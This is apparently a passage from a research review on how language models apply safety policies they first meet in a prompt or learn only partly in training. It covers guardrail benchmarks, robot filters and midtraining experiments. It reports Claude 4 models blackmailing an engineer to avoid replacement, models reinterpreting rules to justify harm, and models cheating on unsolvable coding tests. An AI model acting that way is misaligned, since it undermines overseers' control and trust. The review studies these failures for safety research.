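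On the first task, all the models came closer to the correct answers than random strings did, and Qwen3 with reasoning sometimes produced exact matches in the translation tasks. On the second task, Qwen3 with reasoning had a median similarity to the correct answer of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o and zero for OLMo and Llama. The decline does not show that unfamiliar symbols were the problem, because even with ordinary symbols, a model that applies each of 17 rules correctly 95% of the time would get only 42% of its answers completely right.

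Zimmerman and colleagues also checked whether the answers might have appeared in the models' training data. They searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from the prompts and answers. Only one string appeared, one to four times in some of the collections and always in an unrelated context. They then tested whether a simple statistical model, based on short sequences of words in the same collections, would predict the start of the correct translation. Across 12 variations of the prompts, its most likely continuation was a piece of the correct answer only once, and never in the right order.

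These results are good evidence that language models can follow some rules whose output doesn't resemble their training text. They are much less informative about how reliably models do so. The researchers describe their result as an existence proof, which needs only a few clear successes, but someone who depends on a rule needs to know how often the model breaks it.

### What the tests can show when the training data is only partly known

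The string searches are most informative for OLMo, because its training data is public and was among the collections searched. Outsiders can't search the training data of GPT-4o and Qwen3, which did best on the translation tasks. OLMo's stories and double verbs therefore have the best evidence of novelty, while the more impressive translations could in principle have relied partly on training examples that outsiders can't see. Even that data seems very unlikely to contain an exact copy, given how arbitrary the rules are.

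Similar material in the training data is harder to rule out. Puzzle books, language competitions and forum posts by people who invent languages for fun contain many tasks of this kind. A model could learn from them how to apply a list of translation rules, and a search for specific strings would not find them. The output would still be new, but the training data would already contain similar instructions paired with the right kind of answer.

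Publishing a test makes its later results harder to interpret. Pyatkin and colleagues released their constraints and the programs that check them, so any developer can now train on IFBench. A high score from a model released in 2026 might reflect a better general ability to obey new constraints or simply practice with these 58 constraints. A tester can partly avoid this problem by drawing new rules at random for each prompt. The language that Thimmaiah and colleagues used has five arithmetic operators and six comparison operators, and there are 86,400 ways to reassign meanings within the two groups. A model is unlikely to have practised the specific reassignment it is given, though it may have practised reassigning operators in general.

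Comparing one model's results on two versions of a task is less sensitive to what its training data contained. Llama followed new definitions 56% of the time for unknown symbols and 3% of the time for familiar symbols with exchanged meanings. This gap shows that the usual meanings interfered, even if the training documents are unknown. The comparison can't show whether the remaining errors with unknown symbols came from a lack of similar training examples, because Llama also got a quarter of the programs wrong with ordinary operators.

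## Safety rules a model first meets in its prompt

The allergy clinic wrote its rule about recipes after its assistant's training had ended. Retraining a model for every new policy is slow and expensive, so many developers put the policy in the prompt and expect the model to apply it straight away.

The clinic can give the rule to the assistant, which then has to follow it, or to a guardrail model, a second model that checks requests or answers against a policy. The guardrail only has to judge whether an answer contains a recipe and output "allowed" or "violation". It has surely produced both outputs many times in training, so neither can be missing from the training data, but the pairing of a recipe with "violation" may be. The assistant has the harder job of writing a whole reply that obeys the rule and still helps the patient.

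### A policy that reverses the usual one

Suppose a forum for nurses who treat wounds lets its members share photographs. A typical image policy blocks gory pictures and allows ordinary portraits. The forum needs the opposite on both counts, because its members discuss wounds and have promised never to show a patient's face. In one week they upload 1,000 pictures:

| Picture | Number | Forum's policy | Usual policy |
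|---|---|---|---|
| Wound, no face | 500 | allow | block |
| Ordinary portrait | 100 | block | allow |
| Dressings and equipment | 350 | allow | allow |
| Pornographic spam | 50 | block | block |

A guardrail that applies the usual policy instead of the forum's makes 600 mistakes. It blocks 500 pictures that the forum exists to share and allows 100 that show faces.

Banned images that get published and permitted images that get blocked should be counted separately, because overall accuracy doesn't distinguish them. A guardrail that follows the new policy except that it publishes all 100 banned portraits is right 90% of the time. So is one that blocks every portrait and whose only mistake is blocking one in five of the permitted wound pictures.

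Making the guardrail more cautious doesn't help. Many guardrails can give each picture a risk score and block everything above a threshold, which a developer can lower. But if the scores still reflect the usual policy, the portraits have some of the lowest scores, and the guardrail would block all 500 wound pictures before it blocked any of the portraits.

### The same image under different policies

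*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests conflicts of this kind with five policies, ordered from the most permissive (L1) to the most restrictive (L5). L1 allows offensive, shocking and adult content, and L2 treats sexually suggestive images as safe. L5 forbids any image of a kiss. The paper's test, SafeEditBench, has 62 pairs of images, each made up of a harmful image and a copy without the harmful detail, for example with a camera in place of a weapon. Human annotators labelled the images under all five policies and marked none as unsafe under L1 and 59% under L5.

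The researchers fine-tuned a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on one policy at a time and tested it on all five. The L1 column below gives accuracy. The other columns give F1, which combines the share of flagged images that really break the policy with the share of violations that the model flags, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 21 | 37 | 71 | 70 |
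| On L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On L4 | 63 | 15 | 41 | 74 | 58 |
| On L5 | 41 | 19 | 41 | 73 | 84 |

Before this training, the model got only 47% of the images right under L1. The policy allowed all of them, so the model's mistake was blocking permitted images, as with the wound pictures.

The model trained on L1 learned to call everything safe. Every image in its training data had the same label, so it could fit the data without reading either the image or the policy. Piao and colleagues conclude more broadly that guardrails trained on one policy fail on others, but the other rows show smaller effects. Training on L5 lowered the model's L1 score by seven points, or about eight images, and slightly improved its scores on L3 and L4. Its L2 score was already low before training. The main problem with training on a single policy seems to be that it didn't teach the model to read policies.

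It can also weaken a model's other abilities. QwenGuard-7B, an existing guardrail trained on one fixed set of categories, scored 85 on the test that came with those categories but only 33 on SafeEditBench. On BLINK, a general test of visual perception, it scored 12, compared with 55 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When the researchers asked it how many cars were coming and told it to reply with a single letter, it returned a safety assessment of the street. A model trained by reinforcement learning on the same data kept its general abilities, scoring 54 on BLINK.

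A model can get a fair F1 score without reading the policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure. Its test, PolicyShiftBench, has 2,000 cases but only 265 images, and nearly every image breaks some policies and complies with others. For example, a medical policy may allow nudity that a family policy forbids. The policy shift score is based on pairs of cases that share an image but need opposite verdicts, and a pair counts only if the model gets both right. A model that ignores the policy scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores about 25%. On half of the test, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B had an F1 of 66 and a policy shift score of 2, both roughly what a model would get by calling nearly everything unsafe.

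The researchers also trained their own guardrail, PolicyShiftGuard, in two sizes (3 billion and 7 billion parameters). They kept 12 of the test's 28 policies out of its training. These are the policy shift scores:

| Model | 16 policies of kinds used to train PolicyShiftGuard | 12 held-out policies |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 4% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 12% |
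| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 45% | 56% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 79% | 51% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 74% | 70% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini did slightly better on the held-out policies, so those policies are not simply harder. The smaller PolicyShiftGuard's drop from 79% to 51% therefore probably reflects unfamiliarity, while the larger version lost little. In a human check, people judged 90% of the held-out cases correctly. If their errors were independent, that would correspond to a policy shift score of about 81%, not far above the larger version's score.

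However, the held-out policies use the same seven risk categories as the others and the same attributes, such as whether a picture has a medical context. They only combine these familiar parts in new ways, so the result doesn't show how the guardrail would handle a new category.

PolicyShiftGuard was first trained on 3,000 examples with varied policies, then on matched pairs in which the same image breaks one policy and complies with another. The second stage penalized the model unless it rated the image as clearly more unsafe under the policy it breaks. This stage raised the 7B model's score on held-out policies from 58% to 70% but lowered its score on familiar ones from 83% to 74%. The 3B model gained nothing on held-out policies. Without the penalty, the 7B model's average F1 was 59, compared with 77 for the full method and 73 before the second stage. The matched pairs therefore helped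 the 7B model only when training also made it compare the two verdicts.

A simpler version of the first stage, which didn't shuffle the order and labels of the policies, had already reached 67% on the held-out policies. By this measure, most of the improvement came from ordinary training on varied policies, although Song and colleagues call the matched pairs essential.

### Policies with many rules

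Real policies often have dozens of rules, some of which modify others. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each with three policies written for it. The model under test has to list every rule the chatbot broke.

The easiest policies contain separate rules, including some distractors that cover the same topic but are never triggered by the conversation. At the next level, exceptions can waive a rule, and conditional rules can turn acceptable behaviour into a violation. For example, a request that involves location data may trigger a rule that requires written consent. The hardest policies express all these types of rules in a fictional framework with its own concepts and terms, so that a model can't rely on ordinary ideas about safety.

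The table shows how often models listed exactly the right rules. The figures in brackets give the accuracy per rule that would produce each score if a model's errors were independent:

| | Separate rules | Rules that depend on each other | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of rules | 16.1 | 28.7 | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% (96.2%) | 35.3% (96.4%) | 12.9% (94.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% (96.7%) | 30.4% (95.9%) | 13.7% (94.2%) |
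| Grok 4.3 | 52.7% (96.1%) | 19.3% (94.4%) | 3.5% (90.3%) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% (94.3%) | 2.0% (87.3%) | 0.2% (82.8%) |

The increase in the number of rules is enough to explain GPT-5.5's drop from 54% to 35%, since its accuracy per rule hardly changed. The invented framework, however, made each rule harder. At its earlier accuracy per rule, GPT-5.5 would have listed the right rules for about 30% of these policies, but it did so for only 13%. The weaker models also had trouble with dependencies between rules.

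In a second version of the test, the researchers asked about one rule at a time and gathered the parts of the policy that bear on it. For policies with dependencies, GPT-5.5's score rose from 35% to 52%, and the score of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, an OpenAI guardrail, rose from 2% to 42%. With the invented framework, GPT-5.5 stayed at 12% and the guardrail reached only 8%. Gathering the relevant text therefore helps a model that loses track of a long policy, but it helps much less when a model struggles with unfamiliar concepts.

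Models also made different mistakes at each level. When the rules were separate, models often reacted to a keyword, for example by blaming the chatbot for a claim it had only reported or denied. When the rules depended on each other, models often applied exceptions whose conditions had not been met. In one case, GPT-5.5 handled a conditional rule correctly in ordinary terms but failed on the same pattern in fictional terms, listing the conditional rule itself as broken instead of the rule it modified.

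The low scores on the hardest policies may partly reflect errors in the answer key. Three AI models voted on each label, and experts checked only a sample, with over 90% agreement. Even if 99% of the labels were right, about 28% of the policies with 33 rules would contain at least one wrong label. A different model wrote the policies for each level, so the levels may differ in style as well as difficulty. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how well people do on the task.

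### Guardrails trained to read a policy

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models with downloadable weights that OpenAI trained to reason from a policy the developer supplies. In the report's main test, each prompt contained several policies, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right under all of them. The larger model scored 46.3%, against 32.5% for the general-purpose model it started from and 43.2% for the much larger gpt-5-thinking.

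Training the models to read policies evidently helped. However, OpenAI doesn't say how many policies each prompt contained or whether the models had trained on them, so the score doesn't directly measure performance on new policies. OpenAI also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard reasoning from the policy alone. Reasoning about every item is also slow and expensive, and OpenAI's system uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content to examine.

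Another of its tests suggests that training a model to judge whether text breaks a rule doesn't make the model better at following rules itself. The developer's instructions forbade the model to output a certain phrase, and the user tried to trick the model into saying it. The general-purpose model passed 91% of the time, and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b passed 79% of the time. OpenAI doesn't recommend the safeguard models for conversations with users, and it has not explained the lower score.

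Some apparent failures to follow a policy may come from the format of the input. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) call an input unseen if at least one aspect of it, such as its format or its reliance on an external policy, falls outside what the training data covers. They presented each of 1,000 safety cases in up to five forms, including a single prompt, a conversation and a log of several AI agents at work, and trained a small guardrail model to represent all versions of a case similarly. Its F1 on PolicyGuardBench, which tests judgements under supplied policies, rose from 4 to 65. The training varied the format much more than the policy, so the original low score was probably due in large part to format.

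A score of 65 is still weak evidence that the guardrail uses the policy, because a model that flags everything gets an F1 of 67 if half the test cases are violations. GPT-5.2 scored 82, and PolicyGuard-4B, a guardrail trained to detect policy violations, scored 88. Pham and colleagues do not claim that their guardrail can handle entirely new policies. Its confidence did come much closer to matching its accuracy, which helps a developer decide which cases to send to a person.

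### Acting under new rules

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Boundaries*, tested whether models can act under rules in the prompt. Their test, SpecBench, has five settings, such as stories for children and travel planning. Each setting has about ten safety rules and ten rules about how to be useful, and the prompt contains all of them. An answer scores zero if it breaks any safety rule. Otherwise it scores

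0.3 + 0.7b,

where b is the share of the applicable usefulness rules that it meets. An answer that breaks no safety rule and meets eight of ten usefulness rules therefore scores 0.86. These are some of the averages, with GPT-4.1 as the judge:

| Model | Answers that break no safety rule | Usefulness rules met | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79% | 27% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 69% | 54% |
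| Qwen3-14B | 64% | 71% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 83% | 69% |
| GPT-5-chat | 94% | 83% | 82% |

The tiny Llama model broke safety rules less often than one 70 times its size, apparently because it did little of anything useful. An assistant's failure to follow instructions can often go unnoticed in this way, whereas a guardrail's failure shows when a policy reverses the usual one. If the clinic counted only how often its assistant gave out a recipe, an assistant that refused every question would get a perfect score.

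SpecBench dates from September 2025, and the models it tested are now several generations old. It is also a weak test of how models handle unfamiliar rules. The researchers drew the safety rules partly from existing policies and lists of risks, so most of them probably agree with what the models had learned in training. Two-thirds of the prompts were risky, and many of those were disguised to get past a model's defences. A low score may therefore be due to the disguises rather than to unfamiliar rules.

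Robots provide a more direct test, because experimenters can name an object in a rule that never appeared in training. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, report that written safety instructions can have little effect on how current robot models act, so they trained a separate filter. At each moment, the robot's controller proposes a movement, and the filter estimates whether it would lead the robot to break a rule such as "avoid the milk box". If so, the filter substitutes a movement it estimates to be safe.

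The filter trained with a milk box, a wine bottle and a black book. The researchers then placed two objects in a simulated scene, named only one in the rule, and had the controller steer towards each in turn. A perfect filter would never let the robot hit the named object and would always let it touch the other:

| Task | Objects | Hit the named object | Touched the other object |
|---|---|---|---|
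| Moving a block | seen in training | 26% | 74% |
| Moving a block | new | 52% | 60% |
| Wiping a table | seen in training | 38% | 56% |
| Wiping a table | new | 56% | 70% |

With new objects in the block-moving task, the filter hardly distinguished the object it had to protect from the one it could ignore. The main experiments used only 50 scenes per task, so a gap of eight points could easily be chance. In the wiping task, the gap shrank much less, from 18 points to 14, but the robot hit the named object more than half the time.

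The filter did better when the rule named the coloured block that the robot had to grasp next. Without the filter, the controller always reached for a wrong block first, so it never got the order right. With the filter, the robot grasped the right blocks in 80% of three-block trials, and in 82% when two of the colours were new. With four blocks, new colours reduced the rate from 64% to 44%. Tabbara and colleagues note that the filter works only with types of rule it has trained on. Here those types are avoiding an object and grasping one, so a rule such as "keep the cup upright" would be a new type.

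### Whether reasoning makes up for missing training

A model that reasons before it answers could break an unfamiliar policy into familiar questions. For the nurses' forum, it could check whether the picture shows a face and whether the policy forbids faces. It may have learned to do both in training, even if no portrait in its training data was labeled "violation".

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, tested this with guardrails based on Llama 3.1 8B. One version was trained only on the verdicts for a large set of examples. Another was also trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. On ordinary safety tests, adding the reasoning raised F1 from 83.2 to 84.1. On custom policies that overlapped with the training categories, F1 rose from 87.1 to 87.6. The largest gain, from 81.8 to 88.2, was on CoSApien, whose policies can contradict the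 training categories, for example by allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in legal work.

Reasoning at the time of the verdict doesn't account for all of these gains, because the reasoning version also had more informative training material. In a further experiment that partly separates the two effects, the researchers trained one guardrail to work with or without reasoning. On CoSApien it scored 83.2 without reasoning and 86.5 with it, so reasoning at the time of the verdict added about three points. Repeated runs varied by about one point, so this modest gain is probably real.

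The length of the reasoning also mattered most for unfamiliar policies. A version limited to one sentence of reasoning matched the full version on ordinary tests but scored 83.7 on CoSApien, while the full version scored 88.2. But the one-sentence version increased the average time per case by only 35%, compared with 171% for full reasoning.

Newer studies give a mixed picture. Each row compares a model with less and more reasoning:

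| Test | Model | Less or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafePyramid, invented framework (partial credit for near misses) | GPT-5.5 | 18% | 33% |
| SpecBench, overall score | Qwen3-14B | 51% | 57% |
| PolicyShiftBench, held-out policies | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 12% | 23% |
| PolicyShiftBench, held-out policies | PolicyShiftGuard-7B, first stage only | 58% | 41% |

Reasoning helped all three models without special training for the task, and it helped GPT-5.5 much more with invented frameworks than with separate rules. But it made PolicyShiftGuard perform worse. Song and colleagues suggest that training a model directly on the verdict works better than also training it to write explanations.

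The content of a model's reasoning can matter more than its length. On SpecBench, making Qwen3-14B think for longer left its score at 57%. A method called Align3 raised the score to 63% with almost the same amount of text as the longer thinking. In Align3, the model first considers the usefulness rules, then revises its plan to follow the safety rules, and finally checks the plan against all the rules.

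Reasoning over a supplied policy therefore seems to make up for some missing training, but none of these results suggests that it can replace training. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B got fewer than a quarter of the held-out pairs right even when it reasoned, while PolicyShiftGuard-7B, a smaller model trained on other policies, got 70% right without reasoning. Reasoning and training can also work together. Sreedhar and colleagues added conversations with rules about permitted topics to a reasoning guardrail's training data, and its score on CoSApien rose from 86.2 to 90.9. The conversations did not cover the policies in the test, but they gave the model practice in applying a rule from its prompt.

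## Safety rules taught in training and tested in new situations

A rule in the prompt applies only if someone thinks to include it, so developers also train models to follow the rules that should always hold. They usually do this with examples of an assistant following the rules or with rewards for following them. Training can cover only a small share of the situations a model will encounter in use, and its behaviour in the rest depends on what it learned from those.

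### Why good examples can teach the wrong lesson

Training examples can leave the intended lesson unclear. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a developer who wants a model to favour affordable things and trains it on conversations in which the assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie. The model might learn to favour affordable things, American things, or only certain cheeses. These lessons lead to different opinions about cars or trade policy, but all three fit the examples equally well, so more conversations about cheese would not help the model learn the intended one.

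Safety training can also leave it unclear which rule a model has learned. An assistant that refuses to help a user with blackmail may have learned not to harm people, or only to refuse requests that sound criminal. Both rules lead to the same answer in a chat, but they can lead to different behavior when the model works as an agent, acting on its own with tools such as email, because there may be no suspicious request to refuse.

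Anthropic had this problem with its Claude 4 models, which sometimes behaved harmfully in one family of tests. In these tests, the model handles a company's email, discovers that it will soon be replaced, and can try to prevent this by harmful means, such as blackmailing an engineer. Researchers call such behaviour agentic misalignment. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that the great majority of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools. They think the model fell back on what it had learned from bulk text, where an AI in a dramatic story often behaves badly. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

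### Explaining the rules before showing examples

Li and colleagues used midtraining, a phase between the initial training on bulk text and post-training, to teach models the content of a safety specification and the reasons behind it. The models first trained on machine-written documents that discuss the specification, and only then on examples of the desired behaviour.

The cheese experiment used two copies of Llama 3.1 8B. One was trained on documents that attributed the cheese preferences to affordability, the other on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. Both were then trained on the same cheese conversations. The first came to prefer cheaper options in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

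Li and colleagues then applied the method to agentic misalignment. Their specification explains, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means. The examples were simple conversations with one question and one answer. These are the average rates of harmful behaviour:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 68% | 54% |
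| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents alone nor the examples alone came close to this result. Unlike the training, the test required the model to use tools, read a long history and work out for itself that something was wrong. But the documents dealt directly with self-preservation, the subject of the test.

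With the documents, models also needed 10 to 60 times fewer example conversations to do equally well. However, Qwen3-32B did almost as well without the documents when it had enough examples with written reasoning, so at that point the test could no longer show whether the documents added anything.

In another experiment, three specifications shared the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another added the reasons for them, and the third added more detailed subrules about as long as the reasons. Both additions reduced misalignment. Models trained on only the rules sometimes reinterpreted a rule to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time when trained on only the rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons.

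### Near-copies of a test, advice and stories

The most direct way to fix a failure is to train on situations like those where it occurred. Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of scenarios similar to their tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Harmful behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3%, and using more of this data reduced it to about 1%.

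However, training on near-copies barely changed how often models misbehaved in a separate automated audit, which covered many other kinds of situation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but behaved badly in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

Another dataset worked as well on the original tests with about one twenty-eighth as much text. In its conversations, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gives a careful answer in line with Anthropic's constitution, a long document on how Claude should think and behave. The assistant never faces a dilemma of its own and has no tools. The model trained on this dataset also did best on the broader audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised each answer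 to fit the constitution, the rate of harmful behaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations. Training on both the documents and the stories, followed only by general chat training, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers don't know which features of the stories matter, and any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

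Even a superficial change to the training data helped a little. When the researchers added descriptions of irrelevant tools to ordinary harmful requests, models trained on this mixture improved faster on the agentic tests. Part of the original problem may therefore have been that training never paired tools with a reason to refuse.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on these agentic misalignment tests, but Kutasov and colleagues warn that other scenarios could still lead it to act harmfully. In follow-up research, Anthropic found concerning behaviour by AI models in simulated deployments other than the original blackmail scenarios. Anthropic's production models also changed in many ways at once, so their improvement is weaker evidence for any single method than the controlled experiments are.

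### Rewarding good traits in one field and testing in another

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested whether general traits taught in training carry over to new situations. They described 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model generate difficult conversations in 12 fields, including health, law and engineering. They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with these conversations and rewarded responses that showed the relevant trait. For comparison, they trained a second model for just as long on ordinary data alone.

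The first model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests of safety and benefit, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Its improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and it did significantly worse on three.

In a stricter version, the added conversations were all about health and the tests were not. The model trained on them beat the ordinary one on 17 of 19 tests. One test gives a model programming problems that it can't solve honestly and checks whether it cheats. The score for not cheating rose from 14% to 40%, but the model still usually cheated.

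Jagadeesh and colleagues also checked whether the conversations alone caused the gains. They trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. The gains therefore depended on the rewards, not just on extra practice with difficult topics.

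These results are strong evidence about broad tendencies but weaker evidence about specific rules, because a model can become more honest on average and still fail to apply a particular instruction. A trait such as truthfulness also applies to almost every subject, while a model has to learn a rule such as the allergy clinic's ban on recipes separately, because the general idea of good behaviour doesn't imply it.

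### Audits against published constitutions

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, are public, so outsiders can check whether models follow them. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (2026) describes an audit that divided the constitution into 205 testable requirements and the Model Spec into 197. For each document, an AI auditor then pressured seven models in multi-turn conversations. The audit also included a search for failures that show up in a single answer.

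The violation rate on Anthropic's constitution was 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. On OpenAI's Model Spec, it was 11.7% for GPT-4o and 3.6% for GPT-5.2. In many of the remaining failures, models denied or obscured that they were AI while playing a character, took irreversible actions as agents, or invented precise figures.

The auditors could not tell whether training on the documents caused the improvement. Better post-training in general could have caused it, or newer models might recognize tests more often and behave better during them. The audit also mostly measures how models apply familiar rules in new conversations. It doesn't show what they would do with a requirement that their developers had written down but never demonstrated.

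### An effect that fades with distance

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a less encouraging experiment with a model similar to o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, describing fictional AIs that choose to behave well. A second copy trained on the same number of documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third skipped this phase. All three then learned to reason by training on mathematics, code and similar problems, with no safety training.

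On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copy trained on good behaviour did best and the copy trained on bad behaviour did worst, as expected. On a varied set of chat tests, the two copies trained on documents scored about the same in most cases, and both did at least as well as the third copy. On tests where the models acted as agents, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

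On one of the chat tests, the copy trained on bad examples behaved better than the one trained on good examples. OpenAI suggests that documents with either good or bad examples may have made questions of good and bad behaviour more prominent to the model, so that it later learned good behaviour more easily. The experiment covered only one kind of document, and OpenAI presents the results as preliminary.

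### Teaching seven rules and demonstrating five

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, September 2026) is the closest test of whether a model will obey a rule it knows about but has never practised. The researchers invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews under a set of rules called the Charter. Because the world is fictional, a model can't have learned the rules from bulk training text.

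Seven clauses determine which crew gets a voyage. The first three decide who qualifies, and the other four break ties, in this order:

| Clause | Demonstrated in fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| The crew's skill is at least the voyage's difficulty | yes |
| The crew has made fewer than three voyages this week | no |
| The crew has any specialty the voyage requires | yes |
| Fewer voyages this year | yes |
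| More days since the last voyage | yes |
| More deferrals this quarter | no |
| Lower registry number | yes |

The models first trained on manuals, audit reports, memos and other documents that covered all seven clauses. About half of the documents worked through concrete cases, and the rest only described the practice. The models then had general training in following instructions, followed by training on 8,192 examples of correct assignments. In these examples, only the five demonstrated clauses ever affected which assignment was correct. No example broke the other two clauses, but a model could get every example right while ignoring them.

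Finally, the researchers tested the models on cases that depended on the two missing clauses. Suppose two crews qualify and are tied on voyages this year and days since their last voyage. The first has three deferrals and registry number 27, and the second has one deferral and number 8. Under the Charter, the first crew gets the voyage. A model that learned only the demonstrated clauses would ignore the deferrals and choose the second.

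For comparison, other models went through the same steps but had trained on unrelated documents instead of the Charter. These are the rates of correct choices in cases that depended on a missing clause:

| Model | Unrelated documents | Charter documents |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air (110 billion parameters) | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 37% |

All of these models were almost always right on the five demonstrated clauses, with or without the Charter documents. GLM clearly learned something about the missing clauses from the documents, but it still got nearly half of those cases wrong. The improvement was smaller in both models when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of the two missing clauses with descriptions of the same total length. Part of the original gain therefore came from demonstrations in a different phase of training.

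A second fictional setting gave a worse result. Baines and colleagues wrote documents about "Python 4", an invented version of the programming language, and then fine-tuned models on code that used four of its new rules but not four others. The table shows how often the models applied each group of rules before this fine-tuning and after 1,024 examples:

| Model | Demonstrated rules | Other rules |
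|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 16% → 83% | 48% → 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39% → 88% | 60% → 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 76% → 91% | 75% → 50% |

Training the models on examples of some rules made them less likely to apply the others. The examples used none of the other rules, so they may have taught the models to write Python 4 without them. A developer who demonstrates only part of a safety specification could likewise make a model less likely to follow the rest.

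### A few examples that point the other way

Baines and colleagues also tested motives in the trading world, where a clerk could follow the Charter or hire the cheapest crew. They fine-tuned GLM on examples in which both motives led to the same choice, then tested it on cases where the choices differed. The model followed the Charter 90% of the time when it had also been trained on documents about the Charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time when the documents were about maximizing profit. These results agree with the cheese experiment.

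The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases in which the correct answer was the cheapest crew rather than the one the Charter required. The model trained on the Charter now followed it only 13% of the time. About five times as much midtraining raised this to 17%.

The result is less surprising than the 2% figure makes it seem. The other 98% of the examples fit both motives, so only the 164 distinguished between them, and all 164 favoured profit. The result still matters for real training, because developers can't check every example for motives it might accidentally reward.

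The change did not show up in ordinary conversation. Both versions of the model answered questions about the Charter roughly equally well and were about equally likely to express a preference for following rules over making a profit. An organization could miss such a failure if it only asked its assistant about the rules.

Worked examples also mattered for motives. Documents that included them raised Gemma 3 12B's rate of following the Charter from 22% to 65%, while documents with only descriptions raised it to 37%. In Gemma 3 27B, a prompt reminder to follow the Charter did not significantly improve the rate when it left out the rules, but including the full rules in the prompt did. A model may therefore need a rule in its prompt even after training on many documents about it.

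The main results come from one simple setting, a few model families and usually a single training run per condition. Baines and colleagues used public methods, and they expect that leading developers have better ones.

### Where the results disagree

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the tests were new in different ways. Li and colleagues explained the relevant values in documents and demonstrated them in conversations, then tested the models in an unfamiliar situation. Jagadeesh and colleagues changed the field but kept rewarding the same kinds of trait. In the trading world, the situation stayed almost the same, but no fine-tuning example had shown the rule in use. A model could easily pass the first two kinds of test and fail the third.

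The rules also differ in how much the initial training helps. Bulk text contains many statements that blackmail is wrong, so a model may need only a little further training to act on them. It contains nothing about fictional crews' deferrals. The clinic's rule falls in between, since bulk text includes many referrals to dietitians but no reason to withhold a recipe.

OpenAI's negative result is also compatible with the success of Li and colleagues, who found that documents worked far better when followed by examples of good behaviour. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. Of OpenAI's three copies, the one trained on good behaviour did best on the blackmail test, which agrees with Anthropic's findings.

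The studies disagree about how well the effect of midtraining withstands contrary examples. Baines and colleagues repeated Li and colleagues' experiment on agentic misalignment and confirmed the main result, with a misalignment rate of 6% for Qwen2.5. But the rate rose to 31% when 2% of the examples contradicted the specification, and to 67% when 20% did, about the same as before any safety training. According to Baines and colleagues, the original paper showed a much flatter curve, mainly because it started at about 50% with no contrary examples. That starting point conflicts with the low rate reported elsewhere in the same paper, so the steeper curve is probably more accurate. The midtraining documents still helped, since with 2% contrary examples the rate was 31% with them and 65% without them.

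The cheese result was less consistent when Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models. They tested whether documents and cheese conversations together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, which was clearly true in six of twelve cases and marginally true in a seventh. In several models, the documents about American values increased pro-American responses even without the cheese conversations, so they had a direct effect in addition to any effect on what the models learned from those conversations.

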